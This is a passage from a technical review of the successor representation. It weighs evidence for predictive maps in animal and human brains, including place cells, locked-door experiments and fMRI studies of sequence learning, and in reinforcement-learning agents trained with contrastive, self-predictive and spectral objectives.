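| Equal value | With food at E, A and B are equally good places to be | Compare equal-value states that are far apart, or record before there is any reward |
| Same best action | From A and from B, the best move is to C | Compare distant states that share a best action with neighbors that don't |
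| Symmetry of the task | Swapping A and B leaves the building unchanged | Check distant mirror images, such as A and E |
| Visit frequency | C and D get more visits than the corners | Equalize visits, or include their number as a predictor |
| Recent repetition | Activity from A lingers when the agent reaches C | Record states in random order, and compare patterns from separate runs |
| Structure present before training | C and D happen to have dissimilar patterns from the start | Run the same analysis before learning or on an untrained network |

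The table uses A–B as an example for value, action and symmetry, so high similarity between A and B would be poor evidence for an SR. The difference in similarity between A–C and C–D is more informative, as long as appearance doesn't also change at the doorway.

Including rival explanations as predictors accounts only for those a researcher has thought to measure. *Distributed cognitive maps reflecting real distances between places and views* did this with 32 combinations of place, view and heading, adding differences in image texture and visible landmarks to the physical distances. Before relying on such a comparison, it helps to measure how much the rival groupings overlap. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, used a maze to compare two learning algorithms. In that maze, 62 percent of the pairs of states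 that were equivalent by symmetry also shared a best action, but only 5 percent of the pairs that shared a best action were equivalent by symmetry. Shared actions could therefore partly explain high similarity between symmetrical states, but symmetry could explain little of the similarity between states that share a best action.

Recent repetition is probably the most treacherous look-alike, because states that are close in time during learning are often close in time during recording too. Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019), in *Representational structure or task structure?*, took brain scans from a decision task with 16 states and found a similarity table that neatly reflected how the states followed one another. They then put pure white noise through the same analysis. The resulting table accounted for 84 percent of the variance in the real one, leaving out the diagonal. The signal in a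 brain scan peaks about six seconds after the neural activity, so the responses to successive states overlap. The standard regression separates them, but the estimate it produces is

estimated pattern = true pattern + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε

where X records the expected response to each state over time and ε is noise. The last term depends on X, and therefore on the order of the states. Cai and colleagues propose a Bayesian version of RSA that models this noise directly. It greatly reduces the bias but does not remove all of it when the signal is very weak.

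Measuring representations before and after learning helps separate learned structure from structure that was already there. *Mapping sequence structure in the human lateral entorhinal cortex* did this with 16 objects and left out comparisons within the same block of trials. But the order of the before and after measurements can't be randomized, so effects of timing can look like learning. Milne, Staeubli and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal confounds emulate multivariate fMRI measures of perceptual learning*, scanned 16 people as they learned to recognize ambiguous pictures, using four different schedules. Some schedules produced strong signs of learning in the visual cortex, but also in a region that handles touch. Correcting for the order of presentation removed the effect from both regions. Each schedule had only four people, but checking a control region where no learning effect is expected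 is an easy safeguard for any study of this type.

### Why two-dimensional pictures are weak evidence

Papers often present a map as a scatter plot, with lines joining linked states. The usual method, principal component analysis, finds the directions in which the patterns vary most and plots them along the top two. Park and colleagues prove that if a representation minimizes Dirichlet energy without collapsing, those two directions are the slow eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian. A good map should therefore produce a good picture, though a poor map can produce one too.

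The ICLR blog post *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* starts with 16 random vectors, one for each cell of a four-by-four grid. When plotted, the vectors form a shapeless cloud. Adding to each vector the average of its neighbors' vectors, just once, makes the grid appear. A network could do this by carrying over some activity from the previous state, since that state is always a neighbor in a random walk.

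In the notation of the six-state building, this operation multiplies the vectors by I + P, the first two terms of the SR's sum with γ set to 1. It gives cosine similarities of about 0.83 for A–B, 0.71 for A–C and 0.50 for C–D. One round of blending therefore reproduces the ranking that separated the SR from shortest paths. Only recording in a different order can show that the similarity comes from the immediate past.

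A plot can also show a clear structure when the overall fit is poor. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave a language model random walks on a ring of 16 words, and the ring appeared in the top two components. They also measured Dirichlet energy, divided by the spread of the patterns around their mean, with each state weighted by its number of links. A perfect flat ring scores 0.08 on that scale, and unrelated patterns score about 1.07. The model's score rose from 0.785 with little text to 0.828 with much more, so if anything the fit got slightly worse. The ring was presumably real, but it accounted for a small part of the activity.

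A plot of the top two principal components can also miss structure. When Park and colleagues placed the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order, the top two components still showed the ordinary order of the week, and the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth.

A picture becomes better evidence when researchers test it against chance. Garvert and colleagues drew a flat map of their seven objects from the brain data and found that no two links crossed, but 13 percent of graphs with the same points and randomly placed links also had no crossings. The correlation between distances on the map and on the graph was stronger evidence, because only 0.28 percent of random graphs had a correlation at least as high.

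### Changing the connections

The strongest test changes which states connect and leaves their appearance alone. Suppose the researcher closes the doorway between C and D and opens one between A and E, without changing how any state looks. After enough random walking in the new building, A and E are the hubs, and the predictions are:

| Pair | Steps, before → after | Corrected SR, before → after |
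|---|---|---|
| C–D | 1 → 3 | 0.59 → 0.40 |
| A–E | 3 → 1 | 0.40 → 0.59 |
| A–B | 1 → 1 | 0.95 → 0.82 |
| B–C | 1 → 1 | 0.82 → 0.95 |

A code for appearance predicts no change in any row, and so does structure left over from before training. A shortest-path map and the SR both predict that C–D becomes less similar and A–E more similar, but they differ on A–B and B–C. Neither of those links has changed, and a shortest-path map predicts no change in their similarity, while the SR predicts that the more similar pair becomes the less similar one. Each state also serves as its own control, so the researcher doesn't need to list every way in which two states might look alike.

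Kowalyshyn and colleagues use the same idea when they place one set of 16 words on a grid in some texts and on a ring in others. Experimenters have applied it to rats by locking doors in a maze. Garvert and colleagues achieve something similar across people by assigning objects to nodes at random, so that two objects that happen to be alike occupy different pairs of nodes for different volunteers.

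New connections also change values, best actions, visit counts and what the agent has just seen. The test therefore works best without rewards, with equal visits to each state, and with recordings in random order before and after the change. The timing of the map's revision can also help show how the agent computes it. An agent that learns an SR step by step should keep the old map until it has walked the new routes, whereas one that computes shortest paths from a list of links could revise its map as soon as it learns which door has closed and which has opened.

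## What the tests have found in animal and human brains

When neuroscientists locked doors in a rat maze without changing how the doors looked, the animals' place cells did not respond. Most other evidence is more favorable to a predictive map. Recordings from rats, mice and people show activity arranged by what tends to follow what, though a simpler map often fits this arrangement as well as the successor representation (SR) does.

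### Place cells that fire early

If the place cells' activity at one moment is a row of the SR, as Stachenfeld and colleagues propose, then one cell's firing across the environment is a column. For the agent in the six-state building that always walks from A through C and D to the food at E, the column for E contains 7.29 at A, 8.1 at C, 9 at D and 10 at E. The cell for E should therefore fire at 73 percent of its maximum when the agent is at A.

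When a rat repeatedly runs along a track in the same direction, its place fields (the areas where each place cell fires) stretch backward, toward where the rat is coming from. *Rapid learning of predictive maps with STDP and theta phase precession* (George, de Cothi and colleagues, 2023) lists this skew among the main evidence for a predictive map. It also cites place fields that rearrange after a forced detour and place fields that lengthen along walls, where animals mostly run parallel to the wall.

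The skew is good evidence that firing depends on where the animal usually goes next. However, according to *A predictive map learned from diverse entorhinal inputs* (Kuniyoshi and Yamazaki, 2026), it is prominent in the hippocampal region CA1 but largely absent in CA3, which sends input to CA1. The detour results are harder to interpret, because a barrier that blocks a route is also a new wall, and place cells respond to walls.

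Recordings from single neurons in people are rare. *Human Hippocampal Neurons Represent Space and Reward Consistent with Successor Representation* (Zhang, 2025), a conference abstract, describes 113 hippocampal neurons in neurosurgical patients who chose between two routes in a virtual environment. On one route, 27 percent of the neurons were tuned to place, and 92 percent of those ramped up their firing as the patient approached a goal. On the other route, the figures were 18 and 84 percent. Another 11 percent of neurons responded to the size of the reward at the point of collection, much as the separate reward table R would require. The ramping alone is weak evidence for an SR, because neurons that tracked only how close the next reward was would ramp up in the same way.

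### Pictures with hidden communities

In spatial tasks, closeness in time is hard to separate from closeness in distance, so many experiments on people use sequences of pictures instead. Anna Schapiro and colleagues devised an influential design with 15 abstract images in three communities of five. Each image can be followed by any of four others. For most images, all four are in the same community, but the two boundary images in each community can also lead to a neighboring community. Each image's four possible successors are equally likely, so a learner who tracks only one-step probabilities has no reason to notice when the sequence enters a new community.

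A successor representation (SR) reveals the communities. With γ = 0.9, a random walk that starts on an inner image makes, on average, about 6.9 of its 10 discounted visits to images in the same community, or about 1.4 visits per image, compared with 0.3 for each image elsewhere. Schapiro and colleagues found that images from the same community came to evoke more similar brain activity.

Ezzyat and Clements (2024), in *Neural Activity Differentiates Novel and Learned Event Boundaries*, repeated the design using scalp electrodes (EEG). Their 34 participants watched 1,400 images and checked whether each was rotated, without being told about the communities. They then watched another sequence and pressed a key whenever they felt a natural break. They marked 19 percent of the familiar transitions between communities and 14 percent of the transitions within a community.

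Ezzyat and Clements compared EEG patterns for pairs of inner images shown exactly three positions apart, in stretches where each image appeared only once. The average correlation was 0.35 for pairs from the same community and 0.29 for pairs that spanned a familiar boundary. Because the spacing was equal, this difference cannot be explained by lingering activity, which can make a map appear where there is none. The result does not single out the SR, however. A shortest-path map also predicts it, because inner images from the same community are one step apart on the graph and those from different communities are at least three steps apart. A simple label for each community predicts it too.

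The same recordings contained a little information about what might come next. Ezzyat and Clements trained a classifier to distinguish two communities by their inner images, then applied it to the boundary images of the third, each of which borders one of the two. The classifier slightly favored the bordering community. Given one trial of each kind, it would rank them correctly 51.4 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. The effect was reliable across people but would be almost useless for forecasting a single trial.

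On inner images shown just before a boundary, the classifier performed at chance. An SR predicts this too, since an inner image is equally close to both neighboring communities. The score rose from 0.509 to 0.521 when the sequence had spent longer in the community, which an SR over single images does not explain. Half of the second sequence consisted of stretches that visited each image once, so a long stay did make a departure more likely. People may have learned this, which would require some memory of the recent past as well as a map.

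### Graphs of objects in the entorhinal cortex

Garvert and colleagues tested finer distances with their graph of 12 objects. In the scanner, the entorhinal cortex responded least to an object when the preceding object was its neighbor on the graph, and the response grew with the number of links between the two. At a location taken from an earlier study of spatial maps, they could distinguish pairs of objects three links apart from pairs one or two links apart, but could not distinguish one link from two. None of the 23 volunteers had noticed any structure in the sequence.

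The result is less clear about what kind of distance the brain stores. When the number of links between two objects was tested against the average time between them during training, only the number of links explained the signal. This is evidence against a crude record of elapsed time, but not against the SR, which gives most weight to early visits. A distance measure that ignored direction also explained the signal better than one based on how often each volunteer had seen each transition in each direction. But this was a weak test, because the walks could go either way along every link, so the counts for the two directions differed only by chance.

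The best evidence for something like an SR comes from communicability. Like the SR, this measure adds up paths of every length between two objects and gives longer paths less weight, but it has no discount factor to choose. It explained the signal in the left hippocampal region even after Garvert and colleagues accounted for straight-line distance on a drawing of the graph. It also predicted how fast 26 people responded to an object after seeing another, while the number of links between the two objects did not. This connects the measure to behavior, but the behavior was a button press about an object's orientation, and the brain scans came from different people.

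Baram, Nili and colleagues (2026), in *An abstract relational map emerges in the human medial prefrontal cortex*, controlled for the objects' appearance by placing the same 17 objects on two graphs. The graphs had the same shape but different arrangements of the objects, so two objects could be neighbors on one and far apart on the other. In the scanner, the 23 participants saw a red or blue background that indicated which graph applied, and they sometimes had to choose which of two objects was fewer steps away.

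Activity in the left medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex, varied with distances on both graphs, including the one that did not apply at the time. The effect was modest, passing the statistical threshold in a mask of the entorhinal cortex and subiculum (p = 0.03) but narrowly missing it in a larger mask that included the whole hippocampus (p = 0.053). By the second session, at least a day later, a region of the medial prefrontal cortex also responded to position on the shared shape, regardless of which object was there.

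Follow-up tests found a signal for the applicable graph in the temporal lobe in the first session but not in the second, when participants were choosing more accurately. The difference between sessions was not significant, but it is still a reason not to treat the strength of this signal as a measure of how much people are using their map. Baram and colleagues tested shortest-path distances rather than the SR, so their results support a learned map of relations but don't show that it is predictive.

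### When space and time disagree

In a real city, places that are close in space are usually also close in time. Deuker, Bellmund and colleagues (2016), in *An event map of memory space in the hippocampus*, separated the two by using teleporters in a virtual city. Twenty-six people walked a fixed route through the city 14 times and found 16 objects in boxes along the way. At three points they had to step into a teleporter that moved them instantly to a distant part of the city. Across all pairs of objects, distance in space and distance in time were almost uncorrelated.

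The participants saw the objects in a scanner before and after this training, both times in the same random order. Patterns in the hippocampus became more similar for pairs that people later remembered as close in time, and for pairs they remembered as close in space. Each effect remained when Deuker and colleagues statistically removed the other, but the evidence was then much weaker for time (p = 0.041) than for space (p = 0.0005).

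The separate effect of space is hard to explain by temporal proximity alone. Everyone followed the same route, so an on-policy successor representation would be organized by time along that route and would place the two ends of a teleporter next to each other. The effect suggests that the hippocampus also stores where things are, or that people can work out from the streets how they might have walked. The analysis used the distances people remembered, which don't match the true distances perfectly, so it shows that hippocampal patterns agree with people's memories and only indirectly that they agree with what happened.

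### A sequence that runs one way

An SR should favor the future over the past. Ekman, Kusch and colleagues (2023), in *Successor-like representation guides the prediction of future events*, tested this by flashing four dots at different places on a screen in a fixed order, A-B-C-D, in less than half a second. After 35 people had seen the sequence more than 500 times, some trials showed only one dot. The researchers checked whether the brain, when B appeared alone, also responded at the empty locations of C and D or at that of A.

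In the primary visual cortex, where neighboring neurons respond to neighboring points in the visual field, activity was higher at the locations of later dots than at those of earlier ones. The SR described this pattern better than a model in which any dot reactivates all the others equally, though not by a wide margin (p = 0.028). Activity at the locations of earlier dots fell below the baseline, but the SR predicts no response there.

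The fitted discount factor averaged 0.14, which gives the next dot a weight of 0.14 and the one after it about 0.02. The prediction therefore extends, in effect, only one step ahead, or about a tenth of a second. How strongly a person's visual cortex anticipated the later dots was also unrelated to how well that person detected a delayed final dot.

The hippocampus has no such neat layout, so Ekman and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize the eight possible dot locations from its activity. The classifier was right 15 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. On trials with a single dot, hippocampal activity showed more evidence of later locations than of earlier ones. But when the dots appeared separately at the end of the experiment, a symmetric model, in which activity falls off equally for past and future locations, fitted hippocampal activity better than the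 SR did. The hippocampus seems to have represented the sequence's direction most clearly while the sequence was still in use.

Ekman and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot distinguish a stored SR from a model of the sequence that the brain runs forward when a dot appears. The sequence also never branched, so the average future and the actual future were the same. Such an experiment can show that the brain anticipates, but not whether it would anticipate one particular branch when two were possible.

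### Longer horizons in the subiculum

The clearest support for an on-policy SR comes from the subiculum. *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping* compares recordings from 9 rats and 5 mice with three models. Each model produced a table of how similar the firing was in different parts of a square box. The table from a model with ordinary place cells and no prediction correlated with the recordings at 0.79. For an SR built on those place cells, the correlation was 0.85 when the SR was trained on an artificial random walk and 0.89 when it was trained on the paths of real animals.

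Training on real paths instead of random ones gives a small but informative advantage. Rats and mice like to run along walls and pause in corners. A successor representation (SR) trained on such paths has firing fields stretched along the walls, and some that cover several corners, because an animal in one corner is often in the next soon after. Neuroscientists had already found cells with both types of field in the subiculum. In a square box, 5 percent of the model's units were classified as corner cells, compared with 7 percent of the recorded cells.

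In CA1, the SR had no such advantage. Recordings from 8 rats correlated at 0.85 with the SR trained on real paths, 0.87 with the SR trained on random paths and 0.81 with plain place cells. The first score did not differ significantly from either of the others. These recordings show no sign that animals' habits shape CA1 in an open box, though a small difference would have been harder to detect with fewer animals.

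The best-fitting discount factor (γ) also differed between the two regions. It was about 0.995 for the subiculum and about 0.9 for CA1. Because the models took 10 to 12 steps per second, these values correspond to horizons of roughly 20 seconds and one second. The model's inputs are already place cells, and at γ = 0.9 they pass through it almost unchanged, so the CA1 result is close to what one would expect if CA1 did not predict at all.

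The evidence from backward skew is similar but less certain. As animals changed their preferred direction of running along a wall, fields in the subiculum shifted against that direction (a correlation of −0.22 across 147 cells). The correlation in CA1 was −0.11 across 105 cells, which was not significant. With samples of this size, the two correlations are too close to show that the regions differ.

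### The locked doors

Duvelle, Grieves and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal place cells encode global location but not connectivity*, tested whether CA1 place cells respond when only the connections between places change. They arranged four identical boxes, each 60 centimeters square, in a larger square. Rats could push through saloon-style doors between neighboring boxes. The experimenters could block a door in one or both directions with small metal locks at the top. A rat could see the locks only by rearing up, and otherwise could not tell that a door was locked until it pushed.

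On each trial, a bell rang at one of the boxes and the experimenter threw food into it. The rat went there and foraged for at least 30 seconds before the next bell. A session had 12 trials and lasted about 23 minutes. Each day's sequence had five sessions. All doors were open in the first two and the last, and some were locked in the third and fourth. Five rats completed 30 sequences in total. The experimenters locked one door in both directions in 19 of them and made all four doors one-way in the other 11.

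Within the first quarter of a session with locked doors, the rats were already pushing less on the locked sides than on the open ones. They still avoided the previously locked doors after these were open again.

If place cells encode an SR, the random walker's cell for D in the six-state building with γ = 0.9 should fire at C at 59 percent of its maximum. If someone locks the doorway and the SR adjusts, the cell should stop firing at C. The four boxes formed a ring, so a rat could still go the long way around, but cells near a locked door should have changed more than cells elsewhere.

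Duvelle and colleagues found that rats' place cells did not change their firing maps in response to doors being locked or made one-way. They recorded 261 place cells in the sequences with one locked door and 161 in those with one-way doors. Within 25 centimeters of the doors, the maps from before and after the change matched about as well as two maps from before it. Firing rates did not change more than usual, and fields did not shrink, move or retreat from the locked doors. Of 56 cells that fired near a door that was later locked both ways, only three changed in a way the lock could explain, and just as many changed between the two sessions with all doors open. A decoder trained on an open session located the rat equally well after a door was locked.

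The CA1 cells fired differently in each of the four boxes, and the decoder could identify both the box and the quarter of the box the rat was in. The rat also knew which doors would open, but CA1's map of its location did not include that information.

It is not very convincing to defend the SR by saying that the map had no time to change. Each set of locks stayed in place for two sessions, or about 46 minutes, and the SR has been used to explain changes in place cells over a similar period after a barrier appeared. The rat also doesn't need to cross a connection to unlearn it. Under the temporal-difference rule, the prediction of the far side of a door weakens each time the rat visits the near side and then goes somewhere else, and the experimenters deliberately put food in front of the doors. A better defense is that the rats saw doors lock and reopen on many days, so a slowly learned map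 might have settled on an average, though such a map would be of little use to an animal that adapts within minutes.

A more serious concern is that most of the analyses used only periods of foraging. They did so because a locked door changes a rat's route and speed, and both affect place cells. Foraging data should still reveal an SR that depends only on the rat's current position, since such an SR stays the same whatever the rat is doing. The analysis of fields that extend through doors and the decoder analysis also included runs toward a goal, and neither found a change.

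However, closing a door may have changed an SR little, because the rats rarely went through the doors while foraging. Reaching twelve goals, each one or two doors from the last, required only a dozen or two crossings in 23 minutes, spread over four doors. A rat beside an open door usually stayed in the same box, so an on-policy SR with a horizon of a second would contain few predictions of places beyond the door. Most fields did stop at the doors from the start. Duvelle and colleagues suggest that the SR might do better where animals repeat the same routes. The experiment is strong evidence against a CA1 map of which places connect, but weaker evidence against a short-range record of the rat's habits.

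It is also possible that the brain stores the connections somewhere else. Duvelle and colleagues mention CA3, the subiculum, the medial entorhinal cortex and the prefrontal cortex, as well as patterns across many cells, such as which cells fire together or the order in which they reactivate during rest. The results from the subiculum make this the most promising reply, because an SR with a horizon of 20 seconds would include more trips through doors. But those recordings did not involve locked doors, so they don't show that the subiculum would have responded to them. Accepting this reply would also mean giving up much of the original hypothesis, which was about place cells.

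### How neurons could learn an SR

Temporal-difference learning depends on an error signal that neuroscientists have not found in the hippocampus. George and colleagues propose that two known properties of hippocampal neurons could together produce nearly the same learning. One is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which a connection grows stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after. The two firings must fall within a few tens of milliseconds of each other, but a rat may take seconds to get from one place field to another.

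The other property bridges that gap. Activity in the hippocampus rises and falls about 8 to 10 times a second, a pattern called the theta rhythm. As a rat crosses a place field, the cell fires earlier in each successive cycle. Within a cycle, the cells for places the rat is leaving therefore fire before those for places ahead. Each cycle runs through a stretch of the route in order, compressed into about a tenth of a second, which is short enough for the connections between the cells to change.

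George and colleagues simulated an animal running around a five-meter loop for 30 minutes. The connections it learned accounted for 87 percent of the variance in an SR learned by temporal differences. Without the compressed sequences, they accounted for only 63 percent and no longer reflected the direction of running. The full model reached 50 percent after two and a half minutes, compared with eleven and a half minutes without the sequences. In two rooms joined by a doorway, the full model reached 74 percent after two hours. One weakness is that some of the simulated connections switched between exciting and inhibiting, which real ones don't do.

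Fang, Aronov and colleagues, in *Neural learning rules for generating flexible predictions and computing the successor representation*, take a different approach, in which the network stores only the one-step probabilities P and computes the SR when it needs it. Each neuron stands for one state, and the connection from neuron s to neuron u has strength P(s, u). The current state provides an input φ, with a 1 for that state and 0 for the others. If J is the table of connections, written with the receiving neuron first, the activity x settles where

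x = φ + γJx, and therefore x = (I − γJ)⁻¹φ.

This is the current state's row of M. In the six-state building, an input at A first activates the neuron for A. The first round of signals adds 0.45 each to B and C, and each later round adds the next term of the sum of γᵗPᵗ. The discount factor is the network's gain, which is how strongly the neurons respond to one another. The brain could look further ahead by raising the gain, or less far by lowering it, without learning anything new.

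A longer horizon takes longer to compute. The total activity comes within 10 percent of its final value after 22 rounds at γ = 0.9, but only after about 460 at γ = 0.995. If each round took 10 milliseconds, this would take about a fifth of a second at γ = 0.9 and more than four and a half seconds at γ = 0.995, long enough for a running rat to have moved to a different place.

A simple rule can produce these connections. It strengthens a connection when the receiving neuron fires one step after the sending one, and a second term keeps each neuron's outgoing connections adding up to 1. With a learning rate that started high and fell as a neuron gained experience, the simulated network learned faster than one that used temporal-difference learning.

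This design makes the locked doors harder to explain away. To learn that a door is locked, the network has to change only the connections across that door, and its predictions for every other place then update accordingly. The design also makes it harder to distinguish a stored SR from a model that the brain runs forward, because the network stores the model and produces the SR by running it. Finding an SR in neural activity therefore does not show which of the two the brain stores.

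### Rival accounts of the same map

The oldest rival to the predictive account is the boundary vector cell model, in which each place cell adds up inputs from neurons that fire when there is a boundary at a certain distance and in a certain direction. A new barrier changes those inputs, which explains, without any prediction, why place cells' firing changes after a forced detour. The model is also consistent with Duvelle and colleagues' finding that locking a door need not change the firing if the door looks the same, but they point out that nobody knows how real boundary cells respond to doors.

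But the model also predicts that cells should fire at the same spot in each of four identical boxes. Most of the cells in that experiment did not, so the model needs an extra signal to tell the boxes apart. It has difficulty with recordings from the subiculum too. Its usual form spreads the cells' preferred directions evenly, but the recorded directions clustered at right angles to the walls, as they did in the SR trained on real paths.

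In *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay*, Bakermans, Warren and colleagues (2025) argue that a map learned from transitions takes a lot of experience and breaks easily when the environment or the animal's habits change. They propose that the hippocampus builds each map from parts that the cortex already has. Some cortical neurons encode position, and others encode the distance and direction to a wall, an object or a reward. A hippocampal cell stores a combination of these, such as "this spot, with the reward three steps north". In a new room, the hippocampus combines the same parts in a new way.

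In their simulations, a program trained on such combinations reached rewards in new layouts with several walls, while one trained only on locations failed when the layout changed. The account also fits recordings in which, after a landmark moved, hippocampal cells gained new firing fields at the same distance and direction from its new position. There is no reason to expect a map built only from transitions to preserve that relation.

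Composition explains less when pictures appear in an arbitrary order. The communities of Schapiro and colleagues and the graphs of Garvert and colleagues have no walls or directions to combine, so people must have learned them from the order of the pictures. For these results, the more serious rival explanation is simple association, in which things that occur close together in time become linked in both directions. Association explains the symmetric distances in the entorhinal cortex and the symmetric pattern that Ekman and colleagues found in the hippocampus after the task, but not why a single dot activates the locations of later dots more than those of earlier ones, or why place fields skew backward.

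Some of these accounts can be combined. Bakermans and colleagues allow that an animal may refine its assembled map into an SR as an environment becomes familiar. Place fields crowd around rewards and objects, whereas most SR models assume that the fields are evenly spread and fixed. Kuniyoshi and Yamazaki address this gap with a model in which signals about rewards and objects first determine where the fields lie, and a second layer then learns an SR on top of them.

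An experiment could distinguish between these theories by changing surroundings and routes independently. A low ridge that a rat can step over without slowing down adds a boundary but barely affects where the rat goes. A hidden lock on a door that the rat uses on every lap changes its route without adding a boundary. Theories based on boundaries predict that place cells will respond to the ridge, while the SR predicts that they will respond to the lock. Duvelle and colleagues tested hidden locks, but on doors that each rat used only occasionally.

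## What the tests have found in agents trained by reinforcement learning

Researchers know what objective they trained an artificial agent on, but can only guess what objective a rat's brain learns by. Some training objectives depend directly on how soon one state follows another, so a map of temporal proximity in an agent trained on one of them shows that the training worked. Finding such a map in an agent trained only to collect reward would be better evidence that agents tend to acquire one, because the map would be a by-product. So far, the evidence for these maps is much stronger in agents trained on objectives that depend on timing.

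### Contrastive learning

In temporal contrastive learning, a network learns to distinguish states that came later than a given state from states picked at random. In *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) use this method to train agents that can try to reach any goal state. One network maps the current state and action to a vector φ(s, a), and another maps a possible future state g to a vector ψ(g). The inner product of the two vectors, f = φ(s, a) · ψ(g), is the score for the pair.

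For each state and action in the agent's records, the program draws a random delay, where a delay of k steps has probability (1 − γ)γᵏ⁻¹. The state k steps later is the positive example, g⁺. The negative example, g⁻, is a state that followed some other, randomly chosen moment. Training maximizes the average of

log σ(f(s, a, g⁺)) + log(1 − σ(f(s, a, g⁻)))

Here the function σ converts any score into a number between 0 and 1, which is the estimated probability that the example is positive.

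The best possible score follows from how often each kind of example occurs. Let p(g | s, a) be the probability of drawing g as the positive example, and p(g) the probability of drawing it as the negative one. Among all the examples that pair g with s and a, the share of positives is p(g | s, a) / [p(g | s, a) + p(g)]. The objective is highest when σ(f) equals this share, which happens when

f(s, a, g) = log [ p(g | s, a) / p(g) ]

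Because of how the program draws the delay, p(g | s, a) is the discounted number of future visits to g, scaled to sum to 1 over all states. The score therefore reflects how much more the agent will visit g after taking action a in state s than it does in general.

Without the action, the random walker's ratios from A in the six-state building are 1.24 for A, 1.48 for B, 1.28 for C, 0.75 for D, and 0.62 each for E and F. B's ratio is higher than C's, so contrastive training corrects for hubs automatically. With the action included, the scores can also guide behavior. An agent at A whose goal is E should step to C, which has a ratio of 0.68, rather than to B, which has a ratio of 0.55.

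An observer who wants to use this map faces three complications. The proximity is between patterns from two different networks, so comparing patterns within one network could miss it. The ratio also averages over records collected while the agent pursued many different goals, so it does not describe what the agent does when heading for g. And the agent may not use the map after training. Eysenbach and colleagues train a third network, the policy, to choose actions with high scores. The policy takes only the state and the goal as input, so changing φ or ψ after training would not change the agent's next move.

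### Self-predictive learning

Self-predictive learning needs no negative examples. A network φ encodes the current state, and a second network ψ tries to predict how φ will encode a later one. Lawson and colleagues draw the delay k in the same way as in contrastive learning and minimize the average of

‖ψ(φ(sₜ)) − φ̄(sₜ₊ₖ)‖²

or a similar measure of error. The bar marks a copy of the encoder that each update treats as fixed. With squared error, the best prediction is the average of φ̄ over the possible later states, weighted by their discounted visits. To predict well, the network has to capture the SR, at least as far as its own patterns can express it. Nothing here divides by p(g), so the optimum tracks the discounted visits themselves, and hubs keep their advantage.

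A network could reduce this error to zero by giving every state the same pattern. Training the predictor faster than the encoder helps prevent this. Lawson and colleagues also train the encoder to imitate recorded actions, which forces it to distinguish between states.

Many earlier versions predicted only the next state, which teaches the network about the one-step probabilities P. In principle this loses no information, since P and M have the same eigenvectors. But a robot's state barely changes from one step to the next, so a network can predict the next state quite well by copying the current one. Predicting further ahead makes slowly changing differences between states easier to learn.

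Lawson and colleagues prove that their method recovers the leading part of the SR if the networks are linear, the features start out orthogonal, training samples all states equally, and the transitions are symmetric. Even the random walker's transitions are not symmetric, because from A it moves to C half the time, but from C it moves to A only a third of the time.

To see what networks learn in practice, the researchers trained simulated robots on recordings that each covered at most four cells of a maze, then gave them more distant goals. The table shows averages over four mazes. The correlation is between the similarity of two states' representations and the length of the shortest path between them.

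| Added training objective | Correlation with shortest path | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Self-prediction over discounted delays | 0.66 | 39% |
| SR learned by temporal differences | 0.53 | 36% |
| Contrastive learning | 0.32 | 31% |
| Self-prediction of the next state | 0.27 | 26% |

Robots with better maps reached more goals, but four methods are too few to show that the maps were the reason. In theory, learning from temporal differences should have produced the most useful map, because it can connect states from separate recordings. It came second, so the theoretical optimum is only a rough guide to what a network will learn. Contrastive learning may have scored low because two states from different recordings can appear together only as a negative example. Training therefore pushes their patterns apart even when a robot could easily get from one to the other.

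### Choosing the similarities directly

Spectral alignment is the most explicit version of this approach so far. In *World Modeling Through Spectral Alignment*, Molin, Peng and colleagues (2026) set a target similarity of γ^|i−j| between the patterns for any two moments i and j in a recording. The target is 1 for the same moment and falls toward 0 as the moments get further apart. They then train a single encoder so that the inner products of its patterns match these targets.

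If the same two states occur at many different separations, the error is lowest when their similarity equals the average target, R(x, x′). In a long recording, most pairs of moments are far apart, so this average shrinks as the recording's length T grows. Molin and colleagues prove that

T · R(x, x′) → M(x, x′)/μ(x′) + M(x′, x)/μ(x) − 1(x = x′)/μ(x)

where μ(x) is the share of time the agent spends in x. The first term is discounted future visits divided by how common the destination is, which is the contrastive ratio up to a constant and the choice of when to start counting. The second is the same ratio in the other direction, and the third avoids counting the present moment twice. For the random walker, the limit is 26.7 for A–B, 23.0 for A–C and 16.6 for C–D, so the doorway stands out just as it does in the corrected SR. Adding the two directions together discards the direction of travel.

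The proof assumes a finite number of states and a single fixed policy that can get from any state to any other without falling into a strict cycle, so it does not cover an agent that walks to the food at E and stays there. The theorem also describes the training target rather than the finished network. In the theorem's setting, every pattern has length 1, so its similarity to itself is always 1, but the target for that similarity shrinks to 0 in long recordings, so the network cannot match it exactly.

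Molin and colleagues combined the encoder with a network that predicts how an action will change the pattern. A planner tried out hundreds of action sequences in this model and chose those whose predicted outcome looked most like the goal. They compared this system with LeWorldModel, a similar one whose training keeps the patterns spread out but does not specify which should be close together. Both were tested on 100 tasks in each of three simulated environments where a robot arm handles objects. Their system succeeded on 68 percent of tasks in the first environment, compared with 52 percent for LeWorldModel, 77 percent compared with 49 in the second, and 51 percent compared with 29 in the third. A different distance measure in the planner did not explain the gains.

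This planner uses the map to choose every action, so this agent uses temporal proximity by design. However, the goals were only 25 or 50 steps away. Planning success also did not track how well a probe could read an object's position from the patterns, so a probe for position is evidently a poor substitute for checking whether the distances between patterns suit the planner. Other researchers have used contrastive representations to find waypoints by interpolating between the patterns for a start and a goal.

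### Why learning values might produce a map anyway

Most reinforcement learning agents learn only to predict or obtain reward. Temporal-difference learning still gives some reason to expect a map, because it corrects some errors faster than others.

Suppose an agent in the six-state building keeps a table of values that start out random, and there is no reward anywhere. The correct values are all 0, so everything in the table is error. Each update moves a state's value toward γ times the value of the state that came next. If neighboring states have similar errors, each update changes little and the errors shrink slowly. Opposite errors in neighboring states soon cancel.

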